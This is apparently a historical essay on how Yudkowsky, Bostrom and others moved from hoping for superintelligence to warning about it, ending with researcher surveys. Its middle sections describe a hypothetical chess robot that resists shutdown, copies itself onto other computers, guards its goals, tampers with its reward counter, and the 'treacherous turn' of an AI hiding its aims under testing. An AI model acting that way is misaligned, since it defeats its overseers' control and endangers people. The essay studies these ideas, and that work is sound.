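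Bostrom (1998) answered the next day that builders could add safeguards, such as a clause letting people overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision. He admitted that a mistake might be fatal. He said he would favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, "simply because we want to survive". Yudkowsky had compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom proposed getting into the driver's seat, the earlier the better, and said he hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday about controlling a superintelligence.

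Bostrom and Yudkowsky each held half of the later case for disaster. Bostrom thought intelligence would not make a machine good, but he hoped people could build good values in. Yudkowsky, even while he was urging everyone to hurry, thought that building values in was likely to go horribly wrong, and he hoped that intelligence would make the machine good instead. If both men's doubts are right and their hopes are wrong, a machine will not find good aims for itself and people do not know how to give it any. Yudkowsky reached roughly that position within a few years.

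### An institute to bring it about

Mark Plus, an Extropian, had coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, turned it into a word for an activist, someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and "works to that end". Singularitarianism in this sense is a cause, and it had some rules. A Singularitarian had to want the event for all of humanity and be willing to share whatever happened to everybody else. People who hoped to become gods and leave the rest behind did not qualify. Nor should Singularitarians try to suppress technologies they thought dangerous, which Yudkowsky compared to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. (In 2025 he co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt.)

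He hoped for endless growth for every human being and an end to pain, poverty and death, which he called Apotheosis. He mentioned that 150,000 people die every day, and that all four of his grandparents were alive and he wanted to keep them that way. But he also defended a "Shiva-Singularity", in which the superintelligence kills everyone, because dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age. Almost no one else in this history writes so enthusiastically about an event they admit may be fatal.

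*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) sets out the practical programme. A "seed AI", at first less intelligent than a person, would redesign itself repeatedly until it was more intelligent than anyone and could decide what to do next. Yudkowsky set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, so that the AI would arrive before nanotechnology. He thought a private project would probably be too slow, so he wanted a whole industry to contribute programmers and computing power. The industry would sell AI that helps people write software, because he thought a computer mind would be naturally suited to working with source code. AI companies later built a large business on such tools, though few shared their code as freely as he had planned.

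He assumed that many people would object. Ideally, he wrote, politicians would not interfere and the "citadels of technophobia" would be worrying about something else. If governments did regulate AI, he thought its builders should be ready to evade the rules, and he mentioned moving the project to Australia or China. He also proposed a non-profit "Singularity Institute" to pay for the first prototype and the final project, and expected most of the money to come from Silicon Valley millionaires.

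Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who supplied its early funding. Its purpose was to bring about the singularity, but it is now best known for warning about the danger. Joy had published his own warning a few months before the institute was founded, in the mass-market magazine *Wired*.

### From speed to safety

The change began within about eight months. In the surviving long version of the *Principles*, revised on 19 April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that he had once been sure "that superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this was "probably true", but he no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness to people. He added that "things have gotten a bit more complicated" with the invention of "Friendly AI".

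Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose designers have made it benevolent. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes the design features this would require and how an AI's psychology is likely to differ from a human's. He wanted the AI to treat its programmers' statements about its goals as fallible evidence of what they meant, so that it could correct a bad definition instead of being bound by it for ever. This partly answers his earlier objection to Bostrom. It is also a large change from 1998, because he now treated benevolence as something engineers had to produce and might fail to.

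In 2004 he proposed a goal for such a machine, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act where those wishes agreed. Six years earlier he had considered it immoral to make sure a superintelligence was kind to humans.

In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't mind if an AI used people's atoms for something else. By 2008, he was mainly warning about AI. In a chapter for a book about global catastrophes, he used the same image to argue that an AI need not hate people to kill them, since it could have another use for their atoms.

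| Date | Document | What would make the machine good | What people should do | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Posts to the Extropians' list | Its intelligence | Get there as fast as possible | Promise |
| 1998–99 | Posts to the Extropians' list | Its intelligence, if there is a true morality to find | Hurry, before nanotechnology destroys the world | Conditional on speed |
| 2000 | *The Plan to Singularity* | Left for the machine to decide | Finish a seed AI by 2010 | Conditional on speed |
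| 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI* | The design of its goals | Design it to be benevolent | Conditional on design |
| 2004 | Proposal for extrapolated volition | What people would want if they knew more | Work out how to specify this | Conditional on design |
| 2008 | Chapter on AI and global risk | The design of its goals, which is very hard to get right | Study the problem before building | Conditional, close to warning |

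### Yudkowsky's own account

Yudkowsky told this story himself in a series of blog posts in September 2008, including *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He calls his younger self "Eliezer1997", as if writing about someone else. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he wrote that Eliezer1997 believed any superintelligence would automatically do what was "right". After some debate, Eliezer1997 had worked out an elaborate argument that one could ignore the cases in which life has no meaning.

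The old messages mostly support Yudkowsky's account of his conversion. Such accounts are usually suspect, because a writer who was once completely wrong and then saw the truth seems a better guide than one who was always half in doubt. But his "of course" in December 1996 is as confident as he remembered, and the April 2001 revision, written seven years before the memoir, describes the same earlier certainty. The messages also contain the argument about meaninglessness, although he had it by 3 December 1996, a little earlier than the name "Eliezer1997" suggests.

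The messages from 1998 and 1999 show a less optimistic Yudkowsky than a reader of the 2008 posts might imagine. By 1999 he thought that the machines would probably be right and that people might well die, and he accepted this. In January 1999, when another member suggested that a sane AI would threaten insane human cultures, he replied that if it was really that bad he would side with the AIs. That March he called humanity's treatment by the Powers "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He still favoured going ahead because he thought this chance of a happy outcome was ten times as large as all the others put together.

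By around 2001, he had been saying for years that superintelligence might kill everyone. He then came to think that designers could influence the result, and later that if a machine did kill everyone, the deaths would most likely serve no moral purpose. He had been able to accept extinction for the sake of a higher good, but not extinction through a programming mistake.

The dates also show that the community did not turn from optimism to fear all at once. McCluskey had mentioned hostile machines by 1996, and den Otter wanted delay by 1998. Bostrom wanted safeguards before Yudkowsky did and seems to have changed his view much less. The archive can't show how opinion was divided among the Extropians as a whole, because the members who wrote most dominate it and those who only read the list left no trace. It explains even less about why the public later became worried, since most people had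 never heard of the list.

### Those who did not turn

Max More remained an optimist, for reasons that predated the new worry. In Hanson's 1998 discussion he argued that even a superintelligence would have to work through an economy full of slow people and institutions, so he expected a surge of progress rather than the break in history that others expected. In 2004 he proposed the "proactionary principle", under which anyone who wants to restrict a technology should count what people would lose without it. He directed this mainly at opponents of biotechnology, but it applies equally to AI. However, the principle works best for mistakes that people can survive and correct, and Yudkowsky feared one that they could not. More's Extropy Institute closed in 2006, declaring its mission essentially complete.

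Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had served as the Singularity Institute's director of research, attacked its central claim in a 2010 blog post called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The scary idea was that an advanced AI without a proof of its friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. Goertzel agreed that AI was risky but said that nobody had published a rigorous argument for near-certain doom. This was a fair complaint in 2010, when the case was scattered over hundreds of blog posts. He also doubted that any real system could be proved friendly, and thought that researchers would learn more about safety by experimenting with early AIs than by theorising without them.

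*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which the institute published as a book, collects a long exchange of blog posts from 2008. The two men disagreed about whether one project could suddenly improve itself past the rest of the world, and neither persuaded the other. Yudkowsky thought it could, because a mind that rewrites itself could gain in weeks what evolution took ages to produce. Hanson thought progress comes from many small innovations that spread between competitors, so no single machine would get far enough ahead to take over. If he was right, growth could become very fast without everyone's survival depending on the goals of one program.

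### Sharing a stage

The institute and several partners held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006, and the summits ran almost every year until 2012. Kurzweil, More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all spoke at the first one, as did Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who wanted people to renounce such technologies altogether. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, also spoke. Earlier that year he had offered to match up to $100,000 in donations to the institute. Yudkowsky had hoped for such a Silicon Valley millionaire in 2000, but by the time Thiel arrived the institute was no longer trying to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

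The abstract of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 paper by Singularity Institute staff including Yudkowsky and Salamon, describes the institute's aim in cautious terms, as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute's name was awkward for that purpose, because by then most people who knew the word "singularity" connected it with Kurzweil's forecasts. Yudkowsky complained that the word had picked up unsavoury associations since the institute began.

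In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold the summit and its rights in the name to Singularity University, a training company that Kurzweil had co-founded. In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and it has since reissued its older papers under the new name. The title page of *Creating Friendly AI* now gives Yudkowsky's affiliation as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though in 2001 the institute still had its old name and was still planning to build a seed AI itself.

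## Arguments that made disaster the expected outcome

Good thought an intelligence explosion could end in Utopia or in extermination, and for most of his life he gave no reason to expect one more than the other. Between 2008 and 2014 a few writers argued in print that people should expect the bad ending unless somebody solved a hard problem first. They reasoned in four steps:

1. Intelligence is skill at reaching goals, and that skill can serve any goal. So a superintelligence could have almost any goal.
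2. Having resources and staying switched on help with almost every goal. So a superintelligence will probably seek both, whatever its goal is.
3. Human values are complicated, and nobody knows a reliable way to put them into a machine. So the first superintelligence will probably have a goal that leaves out something people need.
4. A machine that improves itself quickly can become too powerful to stop before anyone notices the mistake. So nobody will get to correct it.

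Together these make disaster the default, meaning what happens if the builders take no special precautions or if their precautions fail.

### A chess robot with one goal

At a conference in Memphis in March 2008, a speaker on military robots suggested that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, replied that chess robots could be dangerous too (transcript in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*).

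Suppose engineers build a robot whose only final goal is to win as many chess games as possible, and it becomes far more intelligent than they are. (A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else.) The orthogonality thesis implies that the robot need not outgrow chess, though many people expect that it would. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defined intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A robot with more of that skill finds better ways to win at chess, but better planning does not by itself make it care about anything else.

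Moral realists, who believe that some moral truths hold regardless of anyone's opinion, may object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover those truths and act on them. The young Yudkowsky believed something like this. Bostrom's first answer came from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom didn't want his thesis to depend on Hume. He argued that even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a machine might have stronger desires that override them, or might be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs.

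Bostrom borrowed a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit to argue that a capable planner need not have sensible goals. The man cares about his own future pain on every day except Tuesday, so he'll accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought him irrational. Bostrom replied that the man might be irrational but could still be brilliant at planning. Even if philosophers define "rational" so that a truly rational being must also be good, people would still have to worry about a machine that is very good at achieving its goals without being rational in that sense.

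In his 2010 paper, Chalmers wrote that if Immanuel Kant was right that a fully rational being is also moral, an intelligence explosion might bring a morality explosion with it. He leaned towards Hume's view that a being's intelligence doesn't determine its values, but he wasn't sure. This is one reason his formal version of the argument has no conclusion about whether the outcome would be good or bad.

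Bostrom's reply to the realists works for the claim he made, which is about what is possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis and also argues about possibility, first that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. But engineers who could build a chess-obsessed superintelligence might never do so, so a realist can accept the thesis and still think good aims are more likely than bad ones.

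### Why the robot won't let anyone unplug it

Omohundro concluded that a robot designed to win at chess would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, even without a fear of death, because it can't win games while switched off. It would also break into other computers and copy itself, because more computing power would help it win. It would protect its goal from changes, since it would win fewer chess games if someone reprogrammed it to play checkers.

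He thought trying to stop the robot from improving itself would not help much. If the engineers locked it out of its own code, it would treat the lock as a problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion at changing itself, it might build another machine to do the work. He said the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom agreed with the idea but disliked the word, because it suggests an urge. Most people fill in their tax returns, he pointed out, and nobody says they have a drive to do it. He called the idea instrumental convergence and listed five things that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue:

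- their own survival
- keeping their final goals unchanged
- becoming more intelligent
- better technology
- more resources

A machine with a modest goal may still act on a large scale. If its goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, it can make them and count them, but it can never be completely certain of the count. It therefore has a reason to build more equipment and check again, provided nothing else in its goals weighs against doing so. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

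He hedged this more than his readers often remember. A machine with reliable expert advice may have little need to become cleverer. If a machine has rivals of similar power, they may already have taken whatever it wants. He admitted that nobody fully understood how such rivalry would change the machine's reasons for acting. His clearest case is a superintelligence with no serious opponents, so the prediction that machines will grab resources is strongest if one machine gets far ahead of everybody else. Whether that would happen is a separate question.

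### Telling it what people meant

The engineers could try giving the robot a better goal. Omohundro supposed that the robot stores its number of wins in memory. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can raise the number directly and never play again. He compared this to laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and stopped eating.

The engineers therefore rewrite the goal so that only real games count, which gives the robot a reason to play billions of them against hopeless opponents. If they require strong opponents, it has a reason to breed or build strong players who will lose. If they forbid it to harm anyone, someone has to define harm. Each correction closes a loophole the engineers have thought of, and the robot can search for the others.

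In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom describes people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In his 2014 book, a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins.

Bostrom agreed with the natural objection to the extent that a superintelligence might know nobody meant that. But what the programmers meant affects its behaviour only if doing what they meant is already among its goals, and the engineers were trying to give it that goal in the first place.

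The argument that disaster was to be expected, rather than merely possible, rests mainly on the engineering claim that simple goals are easier to build than humane ones. Bostrom, writing before anyone had tried to build a superintelligence with either kind of goal, thought it "probably technically easier" to make one that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare.

### No second attempt

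Engineers usually get things right by making mistakes and correcting them. If the chess robot took twenty years to go from clumsy to superhuman, they would probably catch it altering its register or hiding its plug, and they would fix it. But if the change took only a weekend, they might not be able to recover from the first serious mistake they noticed.

Extra time helps only if people can see the mistakes. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi may do best by cooperating with people for as long as it needs them. Bostrom wrote that once it expected to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he called this the treacherous turn. The possibility of such a turn makes a weak machine's good behaviour hard to interpret.

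Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about speed in their 2008 debate. Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. He thought that if modest changes to a brain could make that much difference, a machine that rewrote its own design could change far more abruptly. He took seriously the possibility that a small team's program could pull ahead within hours.

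Hanson looked at economic history instead. The human economy once took hundreds of thousands of years to double in size. Farming cut that to about a thousand years, and industry cut it to about fifteen. He thought intelligent machines might cut it again, to weeks or months. So he expected something much like an explosion, but one shared by many people and machines. The first farmers did not take over the world, because their neighbours copied them. He expected machine intelligence, which he thought would consist of many tools and a lot of knowledge, to spread in the same way. If the chess robot tried to steal computers in such a world, their owners would resist, with the help of machines nearly as capable as the robot.

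Events since then have not fully supported either man. The most capable systems have come from a handful of rich companies that spent enormous sums and trained on much of what humanity has written. That looks more like Hanson's accumulation of knowledge than Yudkowsky's small team with an insight. But single general-purpose systems now do work that Hanson expected many specialised tools to do, and a large lead could still open up. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord explains how. While progress is steady, a laboratory that is a year behind stays a year behind. Suppose the leader then automates its research and works ten times as fast. By the time its rival reaches the same point a year later, the leader has done ten years' work at the old pace. (The lead is smaller if research gets harder as it goes on.)

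Hanson's point that ideas leak can also be a reason for worry. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argued in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that laboratories should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of the explosion, and the laboratory that built it would face too much competition to slow down, even if its models were going wrong. Such a leak would shrink the leader's advantage without making anybody safer.

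A shared explosion could also end badly. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom described a slower disaster that could happen without a single winner. Minds that spend part of their resources on things people value, such as play, would compete with minds that spend everything on growth. Unless someone protected the first group, it would gradually disappear.

### How far the argument reaches

Anyone who finds each of the four steps plausible can still doubt the conclusion. If each step is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 41 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is 81 per cent, and at 50 per cent each, 6 per cent. Small differences in confidence can therefore separate a person who expects disaster from one who thinks it merely possible. The multiplication can also understate the danger, because some disasters don't need every step. Bostrom's playful minds, for example,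 die out without anyone making a sudden leap.

Chalmers's formal argument ends with the creation of superintelligence and does not cover what would happen to people afterward. It therefore needs fewer premises than the argument for disaster, and a reader can be more confident in it. Chalmers discussed limiting a machine's values and confining early systems to a simulated world to observe their behavior, but he treated these as ways to influence an outcome he considered undecided.

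### Machines without a fixed goal

Omohundro and Bostrom made their arguments before modern chatbots existed, and both imagined an agent with a definite final goal. A blog commentary, *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), observes that Bostrom supposes a superintelligence "could be" programmed with stable final goals that overwhelm everything else. Today's developers instead train a neural network on a vast amount of text and then adjust it with feedback on its answers. Critics of the argument say that this training produces a bundle of habits that vary with the situation, and that such a system may have no single goal for which it would take over anything.

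Omohundro replied that inconsistent agents waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles forever. He argued that a machine that can redesign itself would notice the waste and revise its preferences into one consistent goal. Bostrom was less convinced, and he weakened the argument he is famous for by pointing out that consistency takes effort and that an inconsistent agent loses little if nobody is around to exploit it.

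A better reply is that a machine doesn't need a lifelong goal to cause trouble. Companies want agents that finish long tasks, and training for that rewards persistence and finding ways around obstacles. A system whose goal lasts only until Friday still has a reason to avoid being shut down on Thursday. If developers can't tell what habits their training has produced, they can't be sure those habits are safe.

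The critics have a stronger case about literal-minded machines. A current language model can infer that someone who asks for help with chess doesn't want the solar system turned into a chess computer, and it usually acts accordingly. Training on human writing and human feedback seems to instil a good deal of ordinary decency that nobody had to define. This is real evidence against the claim that humane goals are much harder to build than simple ones, at least for systems with today's capabilities.

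In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed over how well future AIs would treat people, and over how relevant it is that current AIs mostly seem "pretty nice". Their main disagreement was over how soon an intelligence explosion is likely. Erdil saw around a 20 per cent chance that one would produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent.

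The treacherous turn, in which a dangerous system hides its aims by behaving well when tested, makes good behaviour hard to interpret. Suppose a safe system behaves well in 99 tests out of 100, while a dangerous one that recognises the test behaves well in 95. Good behaviour is then only slight evidence of safety. If the dangerous system is too clumsy to hide and misbehaves half the time, a safe system is about twice as likely to behave well in a test. Good behaviour is therefore better evidence of safety in today's systems than in more intelligent ones.

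After a period at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, Christiano and Jan Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind every major language model, according to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). Christiano told Patel that better grading of the models' work will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together could have better odds. Three independent ones with a 40 per cent chance each would give a 78 per cent chance that at least one works, although in practice they might all fail for the same reason. Christiano hopes the AIs will find the solution during the explosion, as Good did in 1965, when he wanted the machine to explain how to control it.

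### Bostrom before the warning

Bostrom did more than anyone else to make these arguments respectable, and he came to them through transhumanism. He joined the Extropians' discussions in 1996, as a graduate student in London, and soon co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Ough dates its founding to 1998, while Khatchadourian (2015) implies 1997 in *The Doomsday Invention*. Khatchadourian describes the association as less libertarian and more academic than the Extropians.

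Nick Bostrom was still plainly a transhumanist in his 2002 paper on existential risks, where he counted permanent failure to reach a "posthuman" condition as an existential disaster, even if human life carried on comfortably. He ranked the ways humanity might suddenly die out, roughly by likelihood, and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people might be living. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25 per cent. Yet he wanted superintelligence early because it could help with the other dangers. Good in 1965 and Yudkowsky in 1998 had wanted it early for much the same reason.

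In 2005 the entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, a small part of which paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. According to Ough, the institute's early work was mainly about the ethics of enhancing people. Bostrom later began a book on catastrophic risks in general, but the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, *Superintelligence* (2014). One chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", and Bostrom's answer is mostly yes. He compared humanity to "small children playing with a bomb". Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman recommended the book.

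In an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said that two of his aims had been to draw attention to the neglected idea that successful AI could carry an existential risk and to make some progress on the problem.

### Fuller's complaint

In an essay for IEET, a transhumanist think tank that Bostrom had co-founded, the sociologist Steve Fuller called the book's idea of existential risk "un-transhumanist in spirit". He argued that Bostrom should treat risk as an opportunity rather than a threat. Fuller's model was Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist, who had planned for life after an atomic war. Fuller credited that kind of thinking with social innovations, and suggested that the internet came about in a similar way. He also asked where cyborgs fit into Bostrom's account. If people merge with their machines, he argued, there may be no separate humanity for the machines to destroy.

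Kahn's example applies only to disasters with survivors. Fuller says that losing a substantial part of humanity is much more likely than losing all of it, but he gives no reason why a machine taking everybody's resources would stop halfway. He also takes comfort from the fact that the Cold War's worst scenarios never happened. Bostrom had warned against this kind of inference in 2002, because only people whose world survived can make it.

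Fuller's question about cyborgs is harder to dismiss, since Bostrom's example does need a sharp line between people and machines. But the objection depends on people merging with machines before somebody builds a separate superintelligence, and Fuller doesn't show that this will happen.

He was wrong that Bostrom had given up transhumanist values. Bostrom still hoped for the posthuman future that transhumanists want, and he feared superintelligence because it might destroy that future. Under the 2002 definition, the loss of that future is part of why a superintelligence that kills everyone would be terrible.

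### Back to the promise?

By 2023 Bostrom was worrying in public about too much caution. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* describes an interview in which he spent about four-fifths of the time on existential risk. He then said it was unlikely but possible that people would become so afraid of AI that they never built it, which he thought would be a tragedy. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the interview with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist". In spring 2024 Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, about what would give life meaning if machines could do everything better than people. The book assumes that the transition has gone well but doesn't predict that it will, so this report gives it no label. That April, Oxford closed his institute after a long conflict between the institute and the philosophy faculty.

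In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as some people do. His reason is that some 170,000 people die every day, and that everyone now alive will die anyway if nobody builds superintelligence.

His simplest model assumes the average person has 40 years left to live. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give an average remaining life of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

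People can also wait. On his figures about 2.5 per cent of those now alive die in a year's delay, so the delay has to make the launch safer by enough to compensate them:

| Risk if launched today | A year's wait pays if the risk falls below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 18.0% |
| 50% | 48.8% |
| 80% | 79.6% |

The more dangerous the machine is now, the less a year of safety work has to achieve to justify waiting. In Bostrom's fuller models, too, the best wait is longer when the starting risk is high. In many of them, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully. This plan relies on his assumption that safety research will go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. It also requires company leaders or governments to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping.

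Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) called Bostrom's paper "a striking evolution in his thinking". The mathematician Olle Häggström, a longtime admirer of Bostrom, classed it in *Full speed ahead* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Judging by his own texts, Bostrom changed his emphasis much more than his beliefs. In the 2026 paper he does not dispute any of the four steps. He tries starting risks from 1 to 99 per cent without saying which he thinks is correct. The moral argument also appears in his earlier work. In 2002 he noted that if people already alive matter especially, even a smooth transition eighty years later would be a disaster for most of them, but he declined to settle whether they do. Near the end of *Superintelligence* he wrote that anyone who cares only about existing people has stronger reasons to hurry.

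*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people alive today. If future generations count too, extinction is vastly worse than a delay, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could then be worthwhile. A reply under the paper's LessWrong post, apparently by Bostrom, says that he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered. He does seem to have changed his mind about which mistake the world is more likely to make. In 2014 he thought too few people were worried, and by 2023 he could imagine too many people being worried.

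The rule used for the other texts classifies Bostrom's 2014 book as a warning and his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as conditional. Many readers will see only one of the two. Bostrom had planned to include the case for future generations in the paper, which would probably have favoured more patience. In a note to the online version, he explains that he left it out for length and might never write it.

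## Expert panels, opinion surveys and press counts

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil wrote much of what people have read about the intelligence explosion, but their books don't show how many readers agreed with them. Surveys and counts of newspaper articles give a rough idea, though both have gaps. Regular surveys of AI researchers began only in 2016, and most public polls are about AI in general.

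### How many researchers believed in the loop

At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 voters, 41 per cent chose "never" and another 41 per cent chose more than 50 years. Müller and Bostrom (2016) got these results from the organisers and printed them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. "Every aspect" is a demanding test, but people who gave those answers had little reason to hope for or fear an intelligence explosion in their lifetimes.

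In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body, set up a panel of leading researchers, chaired by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The panel classed both Kurzweil's utopia and stories of robot uprisings as radical views that frighten people. It wanted scientists to explain to the public why such outcomes were unlikely.

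The panellists shared a "deep enthusiasm" for AI and expected great benefits in healthcare, education and science. They doubted the intelligence explosion both as a promise and as a warning, but kept a more ordinary optimism about useful software.

The AAAI panel's doubts are weak evidence of what researchers in general thought, since AAAI chose the members and the chairs summarised their views without reporting a vote. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so they may not all have been doubting the same thing. Horvitz later co-wrote the September 2026 paper with Hinton, Bengio and others that took the possibility seriously.

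In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, put almost identical questions to far more people, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which drew 2,778 replies and was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. A random group of respondents read a short version of Good's argument: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI speeds up technology, including AI itself, and in under five years this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast. They then rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct".

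In 2016, 51 per cent of 232 respondents gave the intelligence explosion argument about an even chance or better. According to AI Impacts, the figure was 54 per cent of 386 in 2022 and 53 per cent of 299 in 2023. Many of these respondents rated the chance as only about even. In the full breakdown in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 29 per cent called the argument likely or quite likely, 24 per cent about even, and 47 per cent unlikely or quite unlikely.

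Researchers hardly changed their minds about the argument in seven years, even though they came to think the loop could start sooner. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, they moved their date for an even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people from 2060 to 2047. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether general AI will transform society are more about the philosophy of how technology changes than about the technology itself. If so, impressive new chatbots won't settle these disputes, which may be why researchers' views of the argument changed so little.

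Most respondents also expected any explosion to take a while. In every wave, the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of such machines, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom asked a similar question about superintelligence in 2012 and 2013, and the median answers were 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty.

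In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but no intelligence explosion, because getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. He pointed out that neural networks had learned to recognise speech, but people had made all the improvements to the learning method. AI companies are now trying to automate that work. Walsh also observed that people debated the singularity more outside mainstream AI than within it.

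By 2026 mainstream researchers were also debating the intelligence explosion. ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement that year, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The paper describes researchers as still divided over whether an explosion is possible and over its risks and timing.

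### Great hopes and great fears together

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists working in or near the field. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Good had proposed an association to study this danger two years earlier. Michie reported the result in one sentence, without exact numbers, and Müller and Bostrom quote that sentence.

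Müller and Bostrom's own survey went to four groups of people, and 170 of 549 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 per cent between five possible long-run effects on humanity. AI Impacts later offered nearly the same five choices, though its imagined machine was more capable and could beat people at every task. These are the average answers, in per cent:

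| Respondents | Replies | Extremely good | Good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
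| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,704 | 23 | 29 | 21 | 18 | 9 |

Across their four groups, Müller and Bostrom reported a 31 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. But 115 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences that one or both of them had organised or hosted, and those people were the most worried. The most-cited authors put the chance at 21 per cent. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI who had spoken at one of the conferences, refused to answer and called the questionnaire "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who had not replied and got three more answers.

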